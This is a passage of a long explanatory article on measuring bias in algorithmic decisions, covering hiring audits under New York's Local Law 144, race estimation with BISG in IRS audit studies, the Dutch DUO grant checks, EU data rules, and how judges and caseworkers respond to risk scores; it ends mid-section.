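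Pooling jobs can also hide a disparity that disadvantages the same group in every job. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and the finance model recommends 30% and 20%. If 900 Black applicants apply to the warehouse and 100 to finance, while white applicants split evenly between the jobs, the pooled recommendation rates are 56% for Black applicants and 55% for white applicants.

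Some offsetting of one kind or the other probably happened at pymetrics. In the 82 positions, the models recommended Black applicants at a rate 29 percentage points below the top group's, on average. That shortfall amounts to 11,513 applications, or 7.5% of all those from Black applicants, which is more than the whole pooled gap of 5.8 points with white applicants. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the top group in a position wasn't always white.)

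The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which counts as a pass, even though 17% of the positions tested showed adverse impact after the correction.

Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately, as US guidelines already recommend for a single employer. They point out that a vendor could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still have acceptable rates when the positions are pooled. A vendor's good record in warehouse hiring doesn't help an applicant who was turned down for a finance job.

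However, testing each position separately makes the samples smaller, so chance affects the results more. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and 974 of the 1,746 positions are missing from the count for Black applicants. We can't tell whether those untested positions would have passed. The minimum, as stated, applies to all racial groups combined, so a position could qualify with too few Black applicants to reveal any but the largest disparities.

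About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect this to make their totals too low, because more complete records would let them test more positions. For any one position, though, including these applicants could raise or lower the ratio.

The study also has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it can't show whether a fairer model would have predicted performance equally well. Bana suspects that behavior in the games is a proxy for race but says the study has no causal evidence. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply outside the United States, where many of the applicants were.

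### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

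If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could get a different ratio between the groups. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of all applicants, the ratio is 0.70.

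The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data across positions and even employers.

Auditors can also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they report its size and selection rate. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have made it 0.90. Leaving out such a small group is reasonable, but a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. In a pooled dataset of 500,000 applicants, a group of 9,500 falls under the 2% limit, though its selection rate would be very precise. In the city's second example, with only 168 applicants, a group of four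 men is large enough to include. Three of them scored above the median, which ties the group for the highest rate. If one of the three had not scored above the median, the group's ratio would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.67.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator. Several employers using tools from the vendor HireVue posted partly identical results, probably because their audits shared an underlying analysis.

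At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), an earlier review, found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two samples differ, but the figures are compatible because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would have at least one below 0.8.

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, and that the tool had selected either all of them or none. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 known members of a group, another 50 applicants have no recorded race, and the top group's selection rate is 50%. The group's rate could be anywhere from 50 of 150 to 100 of 150, so its ratio to the top group's rate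 could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33. Under these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so nobody knows how many should have published an audit, and a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review in which the state comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits. The city's enforcement agency had checked the same audits and found one problem. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency.

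The agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for a firm that conducts these audits. The agency declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since become generally more aggressive under a new commissioner.

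### Overlapping groups

A tool can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, but still mistreat a group defined by both sex and race, such as Black women. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply for a job.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% |
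| Total | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The ratios by race and by sex are both 1.00, but Black women and white men each have a ratio of 0.43. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018).

The more combinations of groups an audit checks, the more likely it is to find a disparity that arose by chance. New York's categories produce 14 combinations of sex and race. If each had 100 applicants with the same 50% chance of selection, at least one ratio would fall below 0.8 about 95% of the time, partly because the group with the highest rate usually got there by luck. With 1,000 applicants in each, this would almost never happen.

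The same effect complicates the pymetrics results. The models recommended 53.0% of Black women and 52.5% of all Black applicants, yet Black women's average ratio was lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.84. One likely reason is that the top rate among many groups combining race and gender tends to be higher than the top rate among a few racial groups. This effect may also partly explain why 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

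Kearns and colleagues limit the influence of luck by weighting each gap by the group's size. For every group in a large collection defined by combinations of attributes, they require

group's share of the population × difference between its selection rate and the overall rate ≤ a chosen limit.

One auditing method weights each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a 30-point gap for 1% of the population counts the same as a 0.6-point gap for half of it. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the audit, but a tool can pass while treating a small group very badly. The number of possible groups grows too quickly for an auditor to check them one by one, so the method trains a second model to search for the group with the largest weighted gap.

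In a 2019 follow-up on four datasets, Kearns and colleagues found that models adjusted for single attributes often still had large gaps for combinations of attributes, and that their method reduced these gaps with a mild loss of accuracy. A related approach, multicalibration, requires scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) found that models with well-calibrated scores overall were often already fairly well calibrated in these groups, so the extra correction helped mainly when a model was poorly calibrated initially.

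### The same person, several models

Even a perfect audit of every group can't show whether the same people are rejected each time. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendations. If each model had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42%, about 3% would have got none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, though that is only about 20 people. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models tend to produce the same result.

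Bommasani and colleagues also had 495 of the models score a random sample of 939 applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated people applying to a realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Retraining a model can change its answer about the same person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained many versions of a model on random resamples of the same data and measured how often two versions agreed about a person. If 90 of 100 versions flag someone, two randomly chosen versions agree 82% of the time. If 50 do, two versions agree slightly less than half the time, and the decision is effectively random. For some defendants in the COMPAS data, the versions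 split almost evenly.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the versions and withheld a decision when the versions disagreed too much. On most of the standard datasets they tested, error rates for people who received a decision were nearly equal between groups, without any fairness adjustment. Some of the gaps that researchers have tried to correct may therefore come from unstable predictions. These error rates exclude people without a decision, who still need one.

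Fairness adjustments can make predictions about individuals less stable. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) found that adjusted models with similar accuracy and similar group results could disagree more about individuals than unadjusted models did.

This instability affects small groups most. Suppose a model always selects 8 members of a group of 20, never selects 7, and selects the other 5 in some training runs but not others. The group's selection rate can be anywhere from 40% to 65%. In a group of 2,000 with the same proportions, the cases that change between runs would mostly balance out if they varied independently. An auditor could test several retrained versions to see how much of a gap depends on the training run. New York's published audits rarely allow even a comparison over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 audit reports from 2023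 with a counterpart from 2024, but without version numbers they often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed.

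## What if group membership is unrecorded or hidden in other data?

Nobody can compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. Pymetrics had no record of race for most of its applicants. Many organizations never ask, some because the law forbids it and others because they assume a system can't discriminate by race if it isn't given anyone's race.

Researchers use the word "proxy" in two ways. It can mean a model input that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode, a gap in employment or the way someone plays a game might. It can also mean an auditor's guess at an unrecorded attribute, made to find out whether a system treats groups differently.

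### Why deleting the attribute doesn't remove its influence

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model is called fairness through unawareness. Suppose a lender trains a model to copy its loan officers, who approved 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, regardless of where they lived. Of the 1,000 applicants in group A, 800 live in the north of the city and 200 in the south. Of the 1,000 in group B, 200 live in the north and 800 in the south. The lender deletes the group column but keeps the address.

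The officers approved 560 of the 1,000 northerners (480 from group A and 80 from group B) and 440 of the 1,000 southerners. With a threshold of 0.5, the model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The officers' 20-point gap has become a 60-point gap. (With the group column, the model would have approved all of group A and none of group B, so deleting it helped a little.)

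Deleting the address as well may not help much if other inputs remain. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have some trait, such as a certain type of phone. That trait alone lets a model guess a person's group correctly 60% of the time. Ten such traits, unrelated to each other within each group, raise this to 73%, and 25 raise it to 85%.

In the example, the address predicts approval only because it indicates the applicant's group. Within group A, the officers approved 60% of applicants in both parts of the city. Most real inputs also carry information that a lender can justify using, so deleting everything that correlates with group membership would leave little to predict with. The lender has to know which group each person belongs to in order to measure how much an input predicts within each group.

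Using the attribute can also help the group that fares worse under a model that ignores it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans after a year out of work. Most of the women were looking after children, and 80 of them would repay, compared with 50 of the men. A lender that requires a 70% chance of repayment and ignores sex estimates a 65% chance for everyone and refuses all 200. If it takes sex into account, its estimate for the women rises to 80%, so they get loans, and the men are no worse off. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for the same reason.

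*Protecting the Protected Group*, a 2019 paper, describes a case in which ignoring group membership hurts everyone. Suppose 90% of people with some trait repay in group A but only 10% in group B, and the rates are reversed for people without the trait. If the groups are the same size, a bank that can't see group membership finds a 50% repayment rate with or without the trait. If it requires 60%, it lends to nobody, so reliable borrowers in both groups can't get loans and the bank misses out on the profit from lending to them. The paper also mentions a rule against using sex to set insurance premiums, which eventually widened the gap between men's and women's premiums.

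### Guessing race from a surname and an address

US credit card and car loan companies have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but they generally can't ask applicants their race, except in a voluntary question for compliance checks. Regulators have instead used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data on surnames and neighborhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, note that regulators used the method to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. The case was controversial, partly because other researchers had found that the method exaggerates disparities.

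Here is an example for a person with a particular surname in a particular neighborhood, in a region of 10 million people.

| | Black residents | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| In the region | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| With the surname | 6,000 (0.6%) | 18,000 (0.2%) |
| With the surname and in the neighborhood | 72 (1.2% of the 6,000) | 36 (0.2% of the 18,000) |

The probability that this person is Black is 72 out of 108, or 67%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages:

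(0.1 × 0.006 × 0.012) / (0.1 × 0.006 × 0.012 + 0.9 × 0.002 × 0.002) = 0.67.

Neither clue says as much alone. Only 25% of people with the surname are Black, and only 40% of people in the neighborhood.

The last row of the table is an estimate. The census shows that 1.2% of all Black residents live in the neighborhood, and BISG assumes that the same is true of Black residents with this surname. If only 36 Black residents with the surname live in the neighborhood, the correct probability is 50%.

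### How the guess distorts the audit

An auditor could use each person's address to assign them to the most likely group. Chen and colleagues show how this can overstate a gap, using the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighborhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. The auditor, however, puts everyone in the rich neighborhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B, and reports a gap of 100 points.

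An analyst can instead weight each person by their probabilities of belonging to each group. Each approved person then counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, and the estimated gap is exactly 40 points. The estimate is accurate because neighbors get the same decision regardless of group. If the lender also favors group A members over their group B neighbors, weighting credits part of that advantage to group B and understates the gap.

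Chen and colleagues tested both methods by guessing race from address alone in about 17 million US mortgage applications, for which lenders do record race. Assigning people to their most likely group overstated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated it. Requiring more certainty before assigning anyone made the overstatement worse. A 90% cutoff left 63% of applicants unassigned, and the Black applicants who remained came from heavily Black neighborhoods, where lenders approved Black applicants less often than elsewhere. Lower cutoffs did better only because two errors partly canceled out, which an auditor can't count on.

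### When two wrong estimates bracket the truth

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines two estimates that err in opposite directions. Suppose an agency inspects some residents of two neighborhoods, each with 1,000 people. Group B makes up 80% of the east neighborhood and 20% of the west.

| Share inspected | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
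|---|---|---|---|
| East | 3% | 4% | 3.8% |
| West | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Both | 1.4% | 3.6% | 2.5% |

The true gap is 2.2 percentage points, but the auditor sees only the last column and the make-up of each neighborhood.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Assign everyone to the likeliest group | 2.6 points |
| Weight by probability | 1.6 points |
| Fit a straight line | 4.3 points |

The straight line runs through the auditor's two data points, an inspection rate of 1.2% where 20% of people are in group B and 3.8% where 80% are. Extending the line to 0% and 100% group B gives estimated inspection rates of 0.3% for group A and 4.7% for group B. The method attributes the whole difference between the neighborhoods to group membership, although part of it arises because the agency inspects more people of both groups in the east.

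Let Y be 1 for a person whom the agency inspects, B be 1 for a member of group B, and b be the guessed probability that B is 1. In large samples, if the guesses are well calibrated,

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

In the example these are 2.2 − 0.16/0.25 = 1.6 and 2.2 + 0.192/0.09 = 4.3. The true value lies between the two estimates if both covariances are positive. The first is positive if, among people with the same guessed probability, the agency inspects members of group B more often. The second is positive if, among people in the same group, it inspects those with a higher guessed probability more often. If both covariances are negative, the first estimate is the higher one, and the true value still lies between them. If one is positive and the other negative, the estimates can both be too high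 or both be too low.

An auditor who makes no assumptions about the covariances can still calculate the range of possible gaps. Nathan Kallus and colleagues published a method for this in 2021. In the example, the gap could range from −5 points, if all 50 inspections fell on group A, to 5 points, if they all fell on group B, so the auditor can't tell which group the agency inspects more. For Chen's lender, the range narrows to the single correct value because everyone in a neighborhood gets the same decision.

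### Tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select them for audit. Elzayn and colleagues, who included IRS and Treasury staff, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,627 audits that followed. They estimated race with a version of BISG that adds first names.

The IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others by the weighted estimate, and 1.71% and 0.36% by the straight-line estimate. If the conditions hold, the gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, and the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Kallus's method could not rule out a gap in either direction. The researchers' own range widened to between 0.70 and 1.74 points when they guessed race from addresses alone.

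To check the conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where voters report their own race. Both covariances were positive. The gap by self-reported race was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after they weighted the sample to resemble the whole country, and both figures fall within the national range. The match covered fewer than half of the records and included only registered voters, but less complete data from six other states gave similar results.

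The same records show how often an auditor would misclassify people by assigning each to the most likely group. With a 50% cutoff, the auditor would classify 32% of Black taxpayers as non-Black, and 35% of the people classified as Black would not be Black.

Most of the gap comes from the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audits people who claim it more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it. But that explains only about a fifth of the gap. Around 70% comes from differences among the claimants themselves, with Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to face an audit. (Among taxpayers who don't claim the credit, the gap was much smaller, and the evidence for the second condition was missing, so the upper estimate is less reliable.)

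Black claimants also had higher audit rates than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoid selective labels. They simulated different ways of choosing which claimants to audit, keeping the total number of audits the same.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
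|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the IRS looks for, much as the hospital algorithm's results depended on whether it predicted cost or health. Many overclaimed credits involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. This error was more common among Black claimants, probably in part because unmarried partners often can't claim each other's children even if they support them. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from claimants who hide business income, and they are disproportionately non-Black.

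The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the simulations can't prove what caused the gap. But public documents describe the main program for these audits as a search for ineligible credit claims, and simulating that search gives the closest match to the actual audit rates. Selecting returns by predicted overclaims also produces a larger gap than selecting them by actual overclaims would. The researchers suggest that inputs such as stand-ins for child custody may predict overclaims less accurately for one group than the other.

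Targeting all unpaid tax would recover more money per audit, but the average audit would cost more. The IRS spends about $370 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other claimant. Audits of the first group would rise from 3% to 93% of the total, so the agency would probably have to audit fewer claimants unless it got more staff.

### The Dutch student grant checks

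From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a simple points system to look for students who collected a grant for living away from home while living with their parents. Students got more points for being young, taking a vocational course or living near their parents. Staff then reviewed the scored students and chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that it was already known in 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for fraud checks. Journalists later found that students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants. But Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) points out that the early evidence of bias also relied on surnames and personal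 judgments.

Better evidence came from Statistics Netherlands, which has records of where students and their parents were born. It gave the auditors only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these figures to compare students of Dutch origin with students who had a non-European migration background, among 248,650 grant recipients in 2014.

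| Stage | Rate for students with a non-European background, relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Points system rates the student high-risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff select the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| Student gets a home visit that finds no misuse | 3.0 times |

Staff added more to the disparity than the points system did. Even among students with a high-risk rating, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select someone with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but couldn't determine from the data how the disparity arose. The work instructions may have contributed, because they excluded student housing from home visits and included a check on whether a student was registered with relatives. The auditors also couldn't tell whether one group misused the grant more often, because DUO's random checks covered too few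 students.

An auditor without official statistics could instead search for groups of similar students whom the system treats differently. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a tool that does this without any data on origin:

1. The tool starts with all students in one cluster.
2. It takes the cluster in which high-risk ratings vary most and splits it into two clusters of similar students.
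3. It repeats this until further splits would make the clusters too small.
4. It checks on a separate 20% of the students whether the differences are larger than chance would explain.

The researchers applied it to the 214,599 students for whom DUO had a usable score, then used the official totals to estimate the make-up of each cluster.

| Typical students in the cluster | Number | High-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
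|---|---|---|---|
| At university, far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

This result is less impressive than it may seem, because the tool used the same three features as the points system and was almost bound to find a cluster of students with many points. The important discovery, who those students were, came from the official statistics. The tool can direct an auditor to a group worth investigating, but it would miss discrimination against people spread evenly across the clusters. Holstege and colleagues describe it as a starting point for human judgment.

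The cluster figures also show how weighting can understate a gap. They imply that about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of all other students had a high-risk rating, a ratio of 1.5. The official statistics gave a ratio of 2.0, but part of the difference between the ratios may be because the official statistics compared students with a non-European background only with students of Dutch origin.

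The Dutch government apologized in 2024 and set aside €61 million for compensation. By then, DUO had replaced the points system with random checks. A state commission has since advised the government to stop profiling people by characteristics such as postcode, education or income in public services, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. Following this advice would remove many proxies from the data agencies use, but they would lose whatever accuracy those characteristics provide.

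### European rules on using sensitive data to test for bias

Europe's main privacy law, the GDPR, restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. These limits protect people from having such records leaked or used against them, but they also make discrimination harder to measure. Age and sex aren't restricted in this way, so European auditors can usually test for differences by sex more easily than by ethnicity.

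The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a, which also covers organizations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

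An organization can use sensitive data under Article 4a only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. European data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep that standard, the National Law Review reports. The organization also has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and security measures such as pseudonyms protect people's identities.
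- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these conditions could complicate an audit. An agency that can get anonymous totals from a statistics office, as DUO did, may find it hard to argue that it needs individual records. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from handing its records to an outside auditor. The auditor might have to send its tests to the company and get totals back, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam, and would depend on the company to run the tests correctly.

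Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias. Article 4a permits everyone else to test for it but states that it "does not create any obligation" to do so. Unless another law requires an employer to collect ethnicity data, it can therefore still decline to do so and avoid learning whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group. The article might not have helped in the Dutch case either, because a points system written by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

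The GDPR may also change. EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a position on a separate proposal to amend it, but the proposal was not yet law in November, according to netzpolitik.org's coverage under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*.

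## What changes when people act on the score?

At DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, the staff who chose students for home visits added more to the disparity than the points system did, so an audit of the points system alone would have missed much of it. Courts, welfare offices and employers also usually leave the final decision to a person, so decisions can be more or less fair than a fairness test of the model suggests.

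### Equal recommendations, unequal decisions

Suppose a court's risk tool assesses 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. In each group, it recommends releasing 800, of whom 180 would reoffend or miss their court date, and detaining 200, of whom 120 would do so if released. The results are identical for the two groups, so the recommendations satisfy all the main group fairness criteria.

Judges then detain 10% of the people recommended for release in group A and 25% in group B. They release 20% of those recommended for detention in group A and 10% in group B. Assume these overrides are unrelated to how each defendant would behave.

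| | Tool, both groups | Judges, group A | Judges, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 80% | 76% | 62% |
| Detained, among those who would cause no trouble | 11% | 18% | 32% |
| Released, among those who would reoffend or miss court | 60% | 62% | 49% |

A harmless defendant in group B is now almost twice as likely to go to jail as one in group A. But the override rates alone don't prove that the judges were wrong. If the judges had good information that the tool lacked, their 200 detentions in group B could have included all 180 risky defendants whom the tool would have released. An auditor needs to know which recommendations the judges overrode, as well as how many.

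A gap can also appear when each judge treats the groups alike. Suppose a tool recommends release for 900 white and 100 Black defendants in a rural court, and for 500 of each in a city court. The rural judge follows 80% of the recommendations and the city judge follows 50%, regardless of race. Together they release 69% of these white defendants and 55% of these Black defendants.

### Bail in Kentucky

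Kentucky used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court before trial. McKay (2025) reproduces its twelve questions in *Who decides?*. Having another case pending added 7 points, for example, and a prior misdemeanor conviction added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer described the case to a judge by phone, giving the risk level but not the points, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

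In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third of cases, so following the recommendation would have required a large change. A judge could depart from it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

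In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared changes in bail decisions for defendants covered by the recommendation with changes for high-risk defendants, who were not covered. The recommendation raised the likelihood that judges would waive money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with similar scores much alike.

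If judges had followed the checklist exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so nearly two-thirds of it came from judges departing from the checklist.

Most of the racial difference in how judges responded came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. The average response was 15 points, and it was about 4 points smaller for a judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political protection in racially mixed places, but this can't be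 tested with the court data. The paper's 2025 revision leaves the racial comparison out of its main text.

Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), also found that judges in whiter areas became more lenient. After allowing for separate trends in each court, Stevenson found no remaining effect of the law on racial disparities in release. The overall share of defendants released before trial rose by only about four percentage points, to 67%, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), and judges later drifted back toward their old habits. Many defendants could already afford their bail, so waiving it didn't always change whether they were released.

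### Young defendants in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the defendant out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff, who had almost the same risk. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the score, but they followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the defendants who received it.

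The researchers also compared defendants who were eligible for risk scoring with those who were not, before and after the scores were introduced. Total incarceration did not change, and they found no robust fall in reoffending. Judges shifted some punishment from low scorers to high scorers, without a clear benefit to the public.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they see young offenders as less to blame. The next table gives the change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones.

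| | Actual change after the scores arrived | Change if judges had always followed the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | Up 12% | Up 53% |

In these lenient decisions, the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that it shouldn't determine the sentence. An audit of predictive accuracy would still count many of the decisions as mistakes. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the score, incarceration would have fallen overall, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

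Racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, although the estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges also gave them harsher sentences than they gave white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, the gap grew because the judges who saw the most Black defendants were the least responsive to advice that would have helped those defendants. Telling judges to rely more on a tool, or less, wouldn't have prevented both problems.

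### When workers know more than the model

Better results have come from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20 that summarizes hundreds of pieces of data about the family. It combines the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care with the predicted risk of another report. If the foster care score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

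For a time, a fault caused some database searches to return zeros, so workers saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what those scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had a way to notice that a score didn't fit. However, most of the errors were small, and a fault that affects scattered cases is a different problem from a bias in every score. The paper also found that the tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial disparities in the decisions studied.

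Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues argued in 2022 that Allegheny's workers made the tool's results less racially unequal. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The first two rows below show what workers did, and the other two show what would have happened under automatic rules.

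| Who would be investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children chosen by workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Children chosen by workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Every child with a high-risk rating | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Only children in the mandatory category | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The gap in the workers' decisions was much smaller than either automatic rule would have produced, but almost the same as before the tool was introduced. The data therefore show that workers kept the tool from widening the gap, not that workers and the tool together narrowed it. There was no control group, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

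The corrected data reversed one of the original results. The tool alone had seemed more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but after the correction the workers were ahead by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The comparison was unreliable in any case, because it measured decisions against the outcomes the tool predicts, and an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal. Workers were also trying to answer a different question, whether the current report called for a visit.

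*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and had to agree on whether to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly selected which families' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children. As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20, but it predicted only removal to foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

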